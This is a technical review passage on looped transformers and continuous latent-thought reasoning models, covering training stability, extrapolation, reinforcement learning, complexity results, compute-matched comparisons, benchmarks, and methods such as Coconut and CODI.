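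A simpler change gives much of that improvement. When Fu and colleagues added the input back at every loop, much as Huginn does, the 12-layer model reached 42.7 percent with nine loops, though it had already reached 43.2 percent with three. The experiments therefore support the new design for keeping training stable, especially at 12 loops, where re-injecting the input did not prevent temporary instabilities. They give little support for using nine loops instead of three at this size. The 14.9 percent improvement that Fu and colleagues emphasise is relative to the original design with six loops, which had already deteriorated.

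Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace the growth to the way a model combines its previous state with the input. They write one loop as

*h*⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = *A* *h*⁽ʳ⁾ + *B* *e* + *N*(*h*⁽ʳ⁾, *e*)

where *A* and *B* are matrices and *N* is the contribution of the transformer layers. If *N* is left out, each loop simply multiplies the old state by *A* and adds the same input term. Should *A* enlarge some direction of the state by 10 percent per loop, 32 loops would enlarge it about 21-fold. If it shrinks that direction by 10 percent instead, about 3 percent remains.

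The largest such factor, the spectral radius of *A*, must stay below 1 for this simplified system to be stable. Simply adding the input fixes it at 1, while a learned matrix like Huginn's leaves it unconstrained. In Prairie and colleagues' experiments, the learned spectral radius was 1 or more in the runs that diverged and below 1 in the runs that converged. Their model, Parcae, restricts *A* to a separate multiplier for each number in the hidden state, and each multiplier always lies between 0 and 1.

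Parcae converged at all five learning rates tested, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. A Huginn-style model with extra normalisation converged only at the lowest two, and one without it converged only at the lowest. Parcae's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was up to 6.3 percent lower than that of Huginn-style models with the same number of parameters trained on the same data.

Because the argument leaves out *N*, which performs most of the model's computation, it cannot guarantee stability in a real transformer. The experiments give it reasonable support, but they also show that controlling *A* is not enough. In a model with 140 million parameters, that change alone allowed training at an average of eight loops to converge, with a loss of 2.97, but the same model had a loss of 8.99 with a single loop. The single-loop loss fell to 3.38 when Prairie and colleagues drew a separate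 loop count for each text in a batch, so that each update covered a wider range of depths.

*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem caused by sharing weights. When a block runs *R* times, each update to its weights combines corrections from all *R* passes, and the updated weights then affect all *R* passes. If the passes reinforce one another, the effect of one update on the output can grow with *R*², whereas with separate layers it would grow with *R*.

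Ouro's training history fits this account. For the first 3 trillion tokens, the model ran eight loops of 24 layers, and its loss spiked suddenly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues then cut the loop count to four. The larger Ouro model later ran four loops of 48 layers, so it had the same 192 effective layers but ran each one half as many times. The researchers also used larger batches and a smaller *β*, so the lower loop count may not fully explain the improvement.

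DeepLoop makes each visit change the running state by less. A part of a layer, *f*, updates the state *x* as follows:

*x*′ = Norm(*αx* + *f*(Norm(*x*)))

A larger *α* gives more weight to the existing state, and a multiplier *β* (unrelated to the one in Ouro's loss) shrinks some of the layer's initial weights. DeepNorm, an earlier rule for *N* separate layers, sets *α* = (2*N*)^(1/4) and *β* = (8*N*)^(−1/4). DeepLoop uses the effective number of layers as *N* and changes the exponents to 1/2 and −1/2. For 12 layers and seven loops, *N* is 84, and the new exponents raise *α* from 3.6 to 13.0 and lower *β* from 0.20 to 0.04.

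In a 24-layer language model with seven loops, DeepLoop lowered the final loss from 2.556 to 2.528. With one loop, DeepLoop and the standard version performed practically equally. Li and colleagues trained each language model only once, and the standard version also arranged its normalisation differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the exponent. Better evidence comes from their test on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network that solves visual puzzles, in which they changed only the scaling. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 36.5 to 39.75 percent, and the standard deviation between training runs was about half a point.

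The standard looped models in this study did not collapse and kept improving up to seven loops, whereas Fu and colleagues' 12-layer model got worse between three and six. No loop count is therefore a general limit, and developers have to find where each recipe fails. *Loop-μP* (2026) develops scaling rules intended to let settings chosen at one loop count carry over to others, which would make that search easier.

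### Running more loops than in training

A model that trains well may still behave unpredictably when a user raises the loop count. Prairie and colleagues tested language models with up to twice their average training count, and the gains levelled off near that average. If *T* is the number of loops at run time and *μ* the average in training, the loss follows

*L*(*T*) = *L*∞ + *Z* exp(−*zT*/*μ*)

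where *L*∞ is the lowest loss the model can approach and *Z* and *z* are fitted constants. A model trained with an average of 12 loops therefore takes twice as many loops as one trained with 6 to close the same fraction of its remaining gap. More loops in training can lower the eventual loss, but the model then becomes more expensive to run well.

Fu and colleagues trained each of their models with a fixed loop count, and every model performed best at that count. The model trained with 9 loops did much worse when run for 12. Huginn appears more flexible, since its predictions improved during training at every loop count tested, up to 64. But the loop counts drawn at random during its training sometimes exceeded 64, so those tests stayed within its training range.

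Results on small algorithmic tasks can depend heavily on chance. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some looped models trained to add binary numbers stayed accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, while others trained in the same way collapsed soon after the training range. When the loop count matched the length of the input, the standard deviation between runs was 0.122, compared with 0.009 for a three-layer ordinary transformer and 0.005 for a 60-layer one. The ordinary models were consistent largely because they all failed on longer numbers.

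*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), which studies the task of deciding whether points in a graph are connected, describes a limited window in which extra loops help, beyond which performance can decline. Tests at one loop count are therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves at another. A developer who lets users choose the count should evaluate the model, including its safety, across the whole permitted range.

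### Reinforcement learning on looped models

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make its rewarded answers more likely. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried it twice on Ouro after fine-tuning the model on about 8.3 million worked examples, mostly in mathematics and code. Neither attempt improved the model significantly.

The first attempt ran into a software problem. Fast text-generation programs are designed for models that send every token along the same path through the network, while Ouro can stop after a different number of loops for each token. The researchers therefore generated text with all four loops and afterwards worked out where the gate would have stopped. The tokens came from the fourth loop's predictions, but training adjusted the model as if they had come from an earlier loop, and this mismatch prevented any gain.

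The second attempt used four loops throughout. Training ran normally, but the model did no better than before. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that models this small had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning. The model still stopped early at run time when that was useful, even though this training had always used four loops, and the researchers could not explain why.

*LoopRPT* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning during pretraining. It treats predicting the next token as a small reasoning problem and rewards the model based on how its output compares with the text that actually follows. Ordinary text can therefore supply the rewards, without a separate set of problems and answers.

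Another possible weakness is that a reward for the final answer gives little information about which loops contributed to it. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, report that looped models reason better when training rewards the sequence of latent states as well as the outcome. Ouro suits this approach because it makes a prediction after every loop, and each prediction could receive a share of the reward. Rewarding latent states would also put training pressure directly on intermediate states that people cannot read, so a developer could not tell from the model's text alone how those states had changed.

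## Judging what extra loops buy

Every extra loop increases computation and delay, so a developer needs to know what it adds that more layers, more parameters or a longer chain of thought would not. Complexity theory gives part of the answer, because some problems need more sequential steps as the input grows, no matter how large the model is.

### Tracking a sequence of swaps

To find where five cups in a row end up after a list of swaps, such as "exchange the second and fifth cups", a person would follow the swaps one at a time, so 1,000 swaps would take 1,000 steps. But two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, and any two rearrangements combine into another. A model can therefore merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at once, then merge the 500 results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number left, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds, and *n* swaps take log₂ *n* rounds,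 rounded up.

A model with a fixed number of layers has a fixed number of rounds of computation, so it can only compute functions in TC⁰, the class of fixed-depth circuits with majority-vote gates. Most complexity theorists believe that tracking five or more items is outside this class. If they are right, every fixed-depth transformer has some input length beyond which no choice of weights tracks the items correctly every time.

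Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a looped transformer avoids this limit if its loop count grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*. Their design runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times, followed by nine closing layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,000 swaps, this takes 89 layer steps. With separate layers tailored to the input length, 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough, or 45 for 1,000 swaps. The proof covers every regular language, meaning any yes-or-no question that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer in one reading of the input. The cup task qualifies because the cups have only 120 possible arrangements.

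Merrill and Sabharwal also show that logarithmic depth is enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. However, their construction needs much more width, because it adds *n*³ filler tokens for a graph with *n* points, or a million tokens for 100 points.

By the same formulas, with rounding included, 32 layers are enough for an ordinary model to handle 64 swaps, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it ignores the rounding.) Fixed depth may therefore not be much of a limitation in practice on this problem, provided training finds the right weights.

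Other ways of adding computation do worse on this problem. Widening a fixed-depth model or giving it more filler tokens leaves it inside TC⁰, as long as the increase is polynomial in the input length. A chain of thought with only logarithmically many steps also leaves it there. A model can solve the problem by writing down the arrangement after every swap, but that takes *n* written steps, while looping takes about log₂ *n* rounds.

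This advantage doesn't extend to every problem. A chain of thought can evaluate a logic circuit one gate at a time, but logarithmic depth is probably too little for this task. Enough loops can still match the chain of thought. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped transformer can reproduce *m* written steps of an ordinary one by running *m* loops over the input plus *m* filler tokens.

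All of these results depend on how much information a model can hold at each position, and numerical precision is the most important assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits in each value grow with log *n*, because identifying one of *n* positions takes about that many bits. Saunshi and colleagues keep the precision fixed but let the hidden state get wider. Their one-layer design for combining rearrangements needs an MLP with more than 14,000 units for five cups, roughly one for each pair of the 120 arrangements. If both precision and width are fixed, neither proof covers inputs of every length. Unlimited precision would also undermine the comparison, because a single number could then encode the whole input and the TC⁰ limit would no longer apply.

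Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that attention gives weight only to the best-matching positions. Real attention always gives the other positions a little weight, and the resulting errors could build up over many loops.

Their experiment tests whether training finds such solutions. They trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five items and measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95 percent accurate. Among models with 6 to 24 layers, doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers. With depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven positions. These figures come from the best training run at each size, and none of the models was looped. They are good evidence that this task needs depth, but they don't show whether repeated layers learn it as reliably as separate ones.

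### What to hold equal

Whether a looped model looks excellent or mediocre depends on what it is compared with. One possible comparison is between a 24-layer block with 1 billion parameters, run four times, and a 4-billion-parameter model run once. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and training takes about three times as many. The table leaves out embeddings and the operations used to compare tokens in attention.

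| | 1B block, run once | 1B block, run four times | 4B model, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for weights at 16 bits | 2 GB | 2 GB | 8 GB |
| Operations per token | 2 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Weights read to generate one token | 2 GB | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| Operations to train on 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

At equal parameters, the baseline is the same block run once, which the looped model should outperform because it uses four times the computation. At equal computation, the baseline is either the 4-billion-parameter model or the small block run once but trained on 400 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

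Memory traffic often limits how fast a model answers a single user, because the processor spends much of its time fetching weights. A 2-gigabyte block is too big to stay in the processor's fast on-chip memory, so the processor fetches it again for each loop, and four loops read as much data as the 4-billion-parameter model does. Looping therefore saves storage here but doesn't make the answer faster. When a server handles many users at once, each fetch serves all of them, so arithmetic is more likely to limit speed.

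The shape of the larger model matters too. A model with 96 layers of the same width takes as many sequential steps as the looped model and needs the same size key-value cache. One with 24 layers of twice the width takes a quarter of the steps and needs half the cache.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that looped models should be compared with models trained using the same amount of computation. By their count, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model with four loops should be compared with an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with 32 loops should be compared with one with 112 billion. The Huginn figure is too high because it multiplies the whole model by 32, although only the middle layers repeat. Geiping and colleagues' own estimate of Huginn's training computation corresponds to about 32 billion parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* gives an equivalent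 of 50 billion parameters for running Huginn with up to 50 loops.

A careful estimate of compute includes more than parameters multiplied by loops. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), which sets up a comparison of two, four and eight loops, also counts the attention computation, any small corrections added for individual loops, and the number of tokens each model processed. Token counts can differ between models because, when training length is set in tokens per parameter, a design that adds parameters also trains on more tokens.

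### Reasoning improves more than recall

Saunshi and colleagues compare each looped model with two baselines, the same layers run once and a model with separate weights for every layer step. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, one layer run once got none right, while one layer run 12 times reached 99.6 percent accuracy and 12 separate layers reached 100 percent. Results were similar on a task where the model must follow a trail of 32 references back through a string of letters.

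On their synthetic maths problems, the gains from extra loops levelled off. One layer scored 24.5 percent when run once, 52.3 percent with two loops, 69.9 percent with four and 73.2 percent with eight. Eight separate layers also scored 73.2 percent. Sharing the weights did not lower the score on these tasks, presumably because each step applies the same small rule to a new intermediate result.

Results are mixed on ordinary text, which also requires a model to remember facts. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models on 250 billion tokens, using a 24-layer model of about 1 billion parameters as the full-size baseline. The table shows average accuracy in percent, except for perplexity, where lower is better.

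| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

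The simple reasoning tasks list assignments such as *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a*, *d* = *b* and ask for the value of one variable, which is either stated directly or copied once from another. On these tasks, a model that runs four layers six times beat the full-size model, which has 24 distinct layers. On questions that had to be answered from memory, the same looped model closed only about half the gap between the small model and the full-size one.

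Twelve layers run twice scored 34.3 percent on maths, five points above the full-size model. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers, with the same number of parameters and the same computation, the maths score fell to 28.3 percent, while perplexity and most of the other scores improved. The five-point lead is therefore weak evidence of an advantage in maths, since changing which layers are looped shifts the score by six points.

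Another of their experiments suggests that part of the benefit comes from making layers alike, even if this saves no parameters. They trained a 24-layer model with separate weights and a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks towards the same values. It scored 36.4 percent on maths and 57.2 percent on the simple reasoning tasks, and its perplexity barely changed. So a developer with memory to spare might get much of the reasoning gain by training an ordinary model with this penalty.

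Accuracy in these experiments rose roughly in line with the logarithm of depth:

accuracy = *α* log *D* + *β*

where *D* is the number of layer steps, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each group of tasks. Each doubling of the loop count thus adds about the same number of points while doubling the computation. Going from 6 loops to 12 gains about as much as going from 1 to 2, at six times the extra cost. On the simple reasoning tasks, *α* was 1.19 times as large for loops as for added separate layers. These were separately trained models, so the formula doesn't predict what happens when a user raises the loop count of a finished one.

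Zhu, Wang and colleagues found a similar split between reasoning and recall with Ouro. In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models were much better at combining facts. At that rate, the 1-billion-parameter block in the earlier example can hold about 250 megabytes of facts however many times it runs, and the 4-billion-parameter model about a gigabyte. More loops would help the smaller model connect the facts it has, but it would still need documents or a search tool for the rest.

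### Huginn and Ouro against other models

Geiping and colleagues report that giving Huginn more loops at run time dramatically improves its performance on reasoning tasks. This shows that the model uses its loops, but not that loops are better than layers. Huginn was trained with about 33 loops on average, so running it with one or two removes computation it was trained to use. An ordinary model would also do badly if someone removed most of its layers. To attribute the improvement to the loops, we would need to compare Huginn with a model trained for the smaller compute budget.

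Ouro's published comparisons set it against ordinary models trained by other companies. The 2.6-billion-parameter version with four loops does well on many tests of reasoning and less well on some others:

| Test | Ouro 2.6B, four loops | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
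| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 66.4 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.7 | 79.6 | 83.7 |

These results support the claim that Ouro performs well for its number of stored parameters. Gemma 3 12B is also a reasonable match for computation per token, since Ouro's four loops use about as much as a 10.4-billion-parameter model. Ouro trained on fewer tokens than either model, 7.7 trillion compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3 8B and 12 trillion for Gemma. Counting parameters, loops and tokens, Ouro took roughly 28 percent as much training computation as Qwen3 8B.

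The models are hard to compare because they were trained on different text. Ouro's later training stages contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked solutions, which could explain some of its lead on MATH500. Among the ordinary models, Gemma 3 4B outscored Qwen3 8B on MATH500 by 68.6 to 62.3 percent, but trailed it by 14 points on the easier GSM8K. These scores probably reflect training data or answer format as well as reasoning ability.

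After Zhu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro to write long chains of thought, the 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 76.4 percent on OlympiadBench, compared with 75.3 percent for Qwen3 8B. But it scored 50.3 percent on AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students, where Qwen3 8B scored 66.7 percent. Ouro used both loops and written reasoning in these tests, so even its OlympiadBench result doesn't show that loops can replace written reasoning.

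### Can loops beat added parameters?

Gao and colleagues built Loopie to compete with an ordinary model on the same training budget. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. The ordinary model follows the design of Qwen3 30B-A3B and has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token. Loopie has 20 billion and uses 2 billion per token.

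Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, whereas Ouro runs the whole stack and then repeats it. Gao and colleagues cut the comparison model's 48 layers to 24 and ran each one twice, which left the amount of computation unchanged. Storing fewer layers also halved the memory needed for intermediate results during training. They used the freed memory for larger batches, which sped up training, and used the time saved to train a bigger model with 27 wider layers.

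They then compared models that took the same time per training step on the same hardware. Loopie overtook the ordinary model's average score on eight benchmarks after about 600 billion of the 800 billion training tokens, and stayed ahead. Loopie also did better in all four smaller comparisons, against ordinary models with 0.15 billion to 1 billion parameters.

Loops can therefore beat added parameters for a developer limited by training time on this kind of hardware. Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token as the model it was compared with. A developer whose software already uses memory efficiently might not get the speed-up that offset this extra arithmetic. Gao and colleagues also did not match the compute needed to run the finished models, where the extra arithmetic recurs with every token.

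The length of training also affects the result. The large Loopie model was behind the ordinary model for the first 600 billion tokens, so a short trial could easily have favoured the ordinary one. Most of the smaller pairs trained on 1,000 tokens per active parameter, far more than the roughly 20 usual for compute-efficient training. The better loop order also depended on training length. Repeating each layer was slightly worse than repeating the whole stack until about 1.2 trillion tokens, and better afterwards.

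Gao and colleagues stop at two loops. In another test, they compared a small model that runs its layers several times with an ordinary model that has proportionally more layers, and looping helped most at two loops. The ordinary model with twice the layers used substantially more training computation than the looped one, so the test doesn't settle which is better with the same training computation. The results suggest that returns fall quickly after the second loop when computation is limited. Ouro's four loops and Huginn's 32 make more sense for someone who is short of memory and has time to wait.

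Loopie's lead over the ordinary model doesn't show that it is better at long reasoning, because the benchmarks mostly test school science, common sense and general knowledge. The lead does suggest that well-trained loops need not sacrifice general ability for reasoning. The finished Loopie scores 92.1 percent on the AIME 2024 maths competition, compared with 90.1 percent for the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B-A3B. But this is weak evidence about the loops, because Loopie had by then gone through 2 trillion tokens of supervised training and reinforcement learning.

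Sharing weights usually makes a model worse at predicting text, but *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports a newer looped design that outperformed ordinary models of the same depth in three comparisons. The looped models reached a lower validation loss while storing 40 to 56 percent as many transformer parameters. They were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so this advantage did not depend on very long training. Their loss was only 0.005 to 0.011 nats (the unit of loss) below that of the next-best looped design, and a lower loss on general text doesn't show whether a model improved at reasoning or recall.

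### Small puzzle solvers

The most striking claims for recurrence come from very small networks trained on puzzles. In ARC-AGI, a set of such puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 2025) tackles these puzzles with two connected recurrent modules, one higher-level than the other. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM, 2025) simplifies this to one tiny network that runs repeatedly.

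TRM's simpler design already suggests that HRM's hierarchy is not essential. In their review, Gao and colleagues describe an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Universal Reasoning Model*, which attributes much of the gain to plain recurrence, as in the Universal Transformer. They also cite controlled analyses showing that several other choices can change the reported scores considerably. These include training on altered copies of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured ones (augmentation), and solving many such copies and keeping the most common answer (majority voting). They also include giving the network a label that identifies the puzzle and continuing to train it on the examples that come with the test puzzles.

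These additions make it hard to tell how much the loops contribute to a puzzle score. Training on a test puzzle's own examples uses computation that a single run of a language model does not, and voting over fifty answers requires fifty runs. To isolate the effect of the loops, an experimenter would have to change only the recurrence and keep the augmentation, labels and voting fixed.

Gao and colleagues conclude that extra computation at run time helps only if the state remains stable from one loop to the next and training gives useful feedback on intermediate answers. They draw on the technical report from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles. The number of loops alone does not explain the results. Their conclusion fits the behaviour of larger looped models, which can deteriorate when run for more loops than in training. HRM and TRM provide limited evidence about language models,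 since a puzzle grid contains nearly everything needed to solve it and tests very little stored knowledge.

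## Feeding hidden states back as continuous thoughts

A continuous-thought model feeds its top hidden state back as the next input, in place of a word embedding. If *h*ₜ is the top hidden state at position *t*, *E* the embedding table and *W* the unembedding matrix, the two kinds of step are

written: *x*ₜ₊₁ sampled from softmax(*W h*ₜ), next input = *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁)

latent: next input = *h*ₜ

A hidden state and a word embedding have the same length, so the first layer can accept either. Because the latent step involves no random choice, training can backpropagate through a sequence of thoughts. But a pretrained model has only received word embeddings as inputs, so developers have to train it to use hidden states. Most research on this family of methods concerns how to do that.

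### Coconut: replacing written steps in stages

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A marker token after the question puts the model into latent mode, and another marker returns it to ordinary text.

Training follows the schedule that Deng and colleagues used to delete written reasoning, except that thoughts take the place of the deleted steps. One GSM8K problem asks for the yearly cost of cutting a lawn. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2 inches of growth, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 months between cuts, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 cuts a year, and 3 × 100 = 300 dollars. With two thoughts per step, training goes through these stages:

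| Stage | Thoughts after the question | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | All four steps and the answer |
| 1 | 2 | Steps 2 to 4 and the answer |
| 2 | 4 | Steps 3 and 4 and the answer |
| 3 | 6 | Step 4 and the answer |
| Final | 6 | The answer |

The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so training pushes a thought to help predict that text, not to encode the written step it replaced. In principle the model could find a better representation than the written one, but the loss does not measure what the thoughts encode.

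Hao and colleagues tried ending latent mode either when a classifier signaled a stop or after a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they kept the fixed number because it was simpler. The final model uses six thoughts on every problem, regardless of difficulty. On GSM8K, using three thoughts per step instead of two made the loss spike between training stages and slightly lowered accuracy.

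They fine-tuned GPT-2 on three tasks. ProntoQA asks whether a statement follows from a chain of rules about invented categories, such as "every lorpus is floral". In ProsQA, which they built, the model must find which of two categories an individual belongs to in a graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links. ProsQA has more dead ends than ProntoQA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
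|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, steps deleted, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On arithmetic, Coconut scored about nine points lower than written reasoning but took about a third of the time (0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26). It scored ten points higher than pause tokens, which is good evidence that feeding the state back helps on arithmetic.

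Continuous thoughts beat written reasoning on ProsQA. However, pause tokens, which feed nothing back, did as well as continuous thoughts within the margin of error, and deleting the reasoning steps outright did nearly as well. The staged training evidently accounts for most of the lead over written reasoning. Hao and colleagues say that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on these logic tasks. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) later removed the thoughts from a trained Coconut model at test time, and its ProsQA accuracy fell from 98.0 to 97.8 percent.

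### CODI: one model as teacher and student

Coconut is trained in stages, so if the model forgets or only half learns something at one stage, the error carries into the next. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's weaker performance on arithmetic to this problem and replaces the stages with a single round of training.

The same network does two tasks. As teacher, it writes out the reasoning and then the answer. As student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Training minimises

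*α* × teacher loss + *β* × student loss + *γ* × matching loss

The teacher and student losses are ordinary prediction losses on text. The matching loss compares the two runs at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins:

matching loss = (1/*M*) Σ |*h*ˡ(teacher) − *h*ˡ(student)|

The sum covers all *M* layers, and *h*ˡ is the hidden state at layer *l*, scaled so that no layer dominates. Corrections from this term change only the student's side, moving it towards the teacher.

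Shen and colleagues use a derivation to justify the choice of a single token. They show that written reasoning changes the hidden state at the colon roughly by adding a shift that depends on the reasoning, so a student that reproduces the shift should arrive at the same answer. The derivation is more a motivation than a proof because it leaves out the softmax in attention. The experiments provide better support, since GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 24.5 percent without the matching loss.

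The last written step must be removed from the teacher's input. In the lawn problem, that step contains 300, so the teacher could copy the number to the colon without the hidden state there reflecting any of the reasoning. Accuracy fell to 31.7 percent when the last step was left in. It fell to 27.1 percent with a separate, frozen teacher, though most of that loss disappeared when the student was also trained to write out its reasoning.

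CODI's 43.7 percent nearly equals the 44.1 percent GPT-2 scored with written reasoning and is well above the 34.1 percent reported for Coconut. CODI falls further behind on Llama 3.2 1B, scoring 55.6 percent against 61.6 percent for written reasoning. On each of three other sets of maths problems, CODI beat written reasoning with GPT-2 but lost to it with Llama.

CODI's six thoughts and two markers take eight positions. Solutions written as bare equations average 25 tokens with GPT-2, and Shen and colleagues report a compression of 3.1 times and a speed-up of 2.7 times. Full-sentence solutions average 62 tokens, which raises the compression to 7.8 times. CODI still uses eight positions, so the higher ratio mostly reflects wordier text. With GPT-2, CODI was also less accurate when it learned from full sentences, at 35.3 percent.

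### Several search branches in one vector

A single vector can represent many words as a sum, whereas a token names only one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can use such sums to follow every branch of a search at once.

Take a graph with the one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and G→H, and ask whether A leads to E or to H. A written chain has to choose. If it goes to B, it reaches D, finds no way on and must either backtrack or invent a link. Now let *a*, *b*, *c* and so on be the embeddings of the points. In the proof, the continuous thoughts are

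thought 0 = *a*

thought 1 = (*a* + *b* + *c*) / √3

thought 2 = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e*) / √5

Each thought is the sum of all points reachable so far, scaled to length 1. To answer, the model measures how much of each candidate the last thought contains. The result is 1/√5 (about 0.45) for E and 0 for H.

Two layers are enough to compute the next thought from the current one. The first layer's attention copies the start and end of each link onto a token that stands for the link. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose start it already contains and adds the ends of those links to itself. An MLP then removes faint traces of other points and gives the remaining points equal weight.

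The theorem says that one fixed set of weights solves this problem for every graph up to a given size, with as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest number of links on a shortest path between two points. It rests on strong assumptions:

- Zhu, Hao and colleagues choose the weights by hand, so the proof does not show that training would find them.
- Every point in the graph is a token of its own, and the input has a maximum length.
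- The embeddings are exactly perpendicular to one another, which requires a hidden state at least as wide as the vocabulary.
- Exactly one of the two candidates is reachable.

The width assumption is the furthest from practice. As written, the construction needs three perpendicular copies of the vocabulary, so a model with a 130,000-token vocabulary would need hidden states of more than 390,000 numbers, while those of real models have several thousand. Zhu, Hao and colleagues suggest that nearly perpendicular directions could share a smaller space, but the theorem does not cover that case, and the overlaps would add noise at every step.

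The comparison with written reasoning also relies on the best known written method. For a transformer of fixed depth, that method takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* points, while the number of continuous thoughts is always below *n*. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and Zhu, Hao and colleagues list this as an open problem. Continuous thoughts also advance only one link at a time, so a line of 1,000 points takes 999 thoughts in sequence. In Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction, the number of loops grows only with log *n*, but it needs a very large number of filler tokens.

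*Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, examines why training would produce such sums when the model is shown only one correct path. It analyses a simplified two-layer transformer on the same problem. Under mild assumptions, the quantity that controls how strongly the model favours locally matching links stays bounded during training, so the model never commits fully to one branch. This makes superposition more plausible as a learned behaviour, though only for this task and a very small network.

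Keeping several reasoning paths open isn't always an advantage. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that choosing a token commits written reasoning to one path, which risks an early mistake but permits precise computation. Coconut's weaker performance on arithmetic would fit this account, since each intermediate step has one correct value and carrying several helps little.

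### Why longer chains of thoughts are hard to train

When a developer trains a model on written reasoning, every token of the solution is known in advance, so the model can process all 1,000 tokens of a long solution in one parallel pass. The model can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it. Coconut therefore needs *n* + 1 sequential passes for *n* thoughts, so a chain of 1,000 thoughts would need 1,001. Caching avoids repeated arithmetic, but the passes must still run one after another. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as a problem for many kinds of recurrence, which developers must unroll step by step even when they have the correct text to train on.

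Thoughts also lack a direct training target, because datasets contain the correct tokens for written steps but not the correct hidden states. Without its staged training, Coconut did worse on GSM8K than a model trained on answers alone. In CODI, the training signal for the first thought has to pass back through all the later ones, which Shen and colleagues expect to become harder with longer chains. SIM-CoT adds a second decoder during training to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought. All these methods depend on written solutions, so they offer no obvious way to learn reasoning that nobody has written down.

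The lack of randomness complicates reinforcement learning. With written reasoning, a developer samples several solutions to the same question and makes the successful ones more likely. A Coconut or CODI model produces the same six thoughts every time it sees the same question. Only the words of the answer can vary, so the developer has no alternative lines of thought to compare. For the same reason, a user cannot improve accuracy by running the model many times and taking the most common answer.

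*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the thoughts random. At each step, the model outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the next thought, then draws the thought from those bell-shaped distributions. It also outputs a probability of stopping, so the number of thoughts can vary with the question. Flow matching, which repeatedly refines noise into a thought, is another way to produce varied thoughts.

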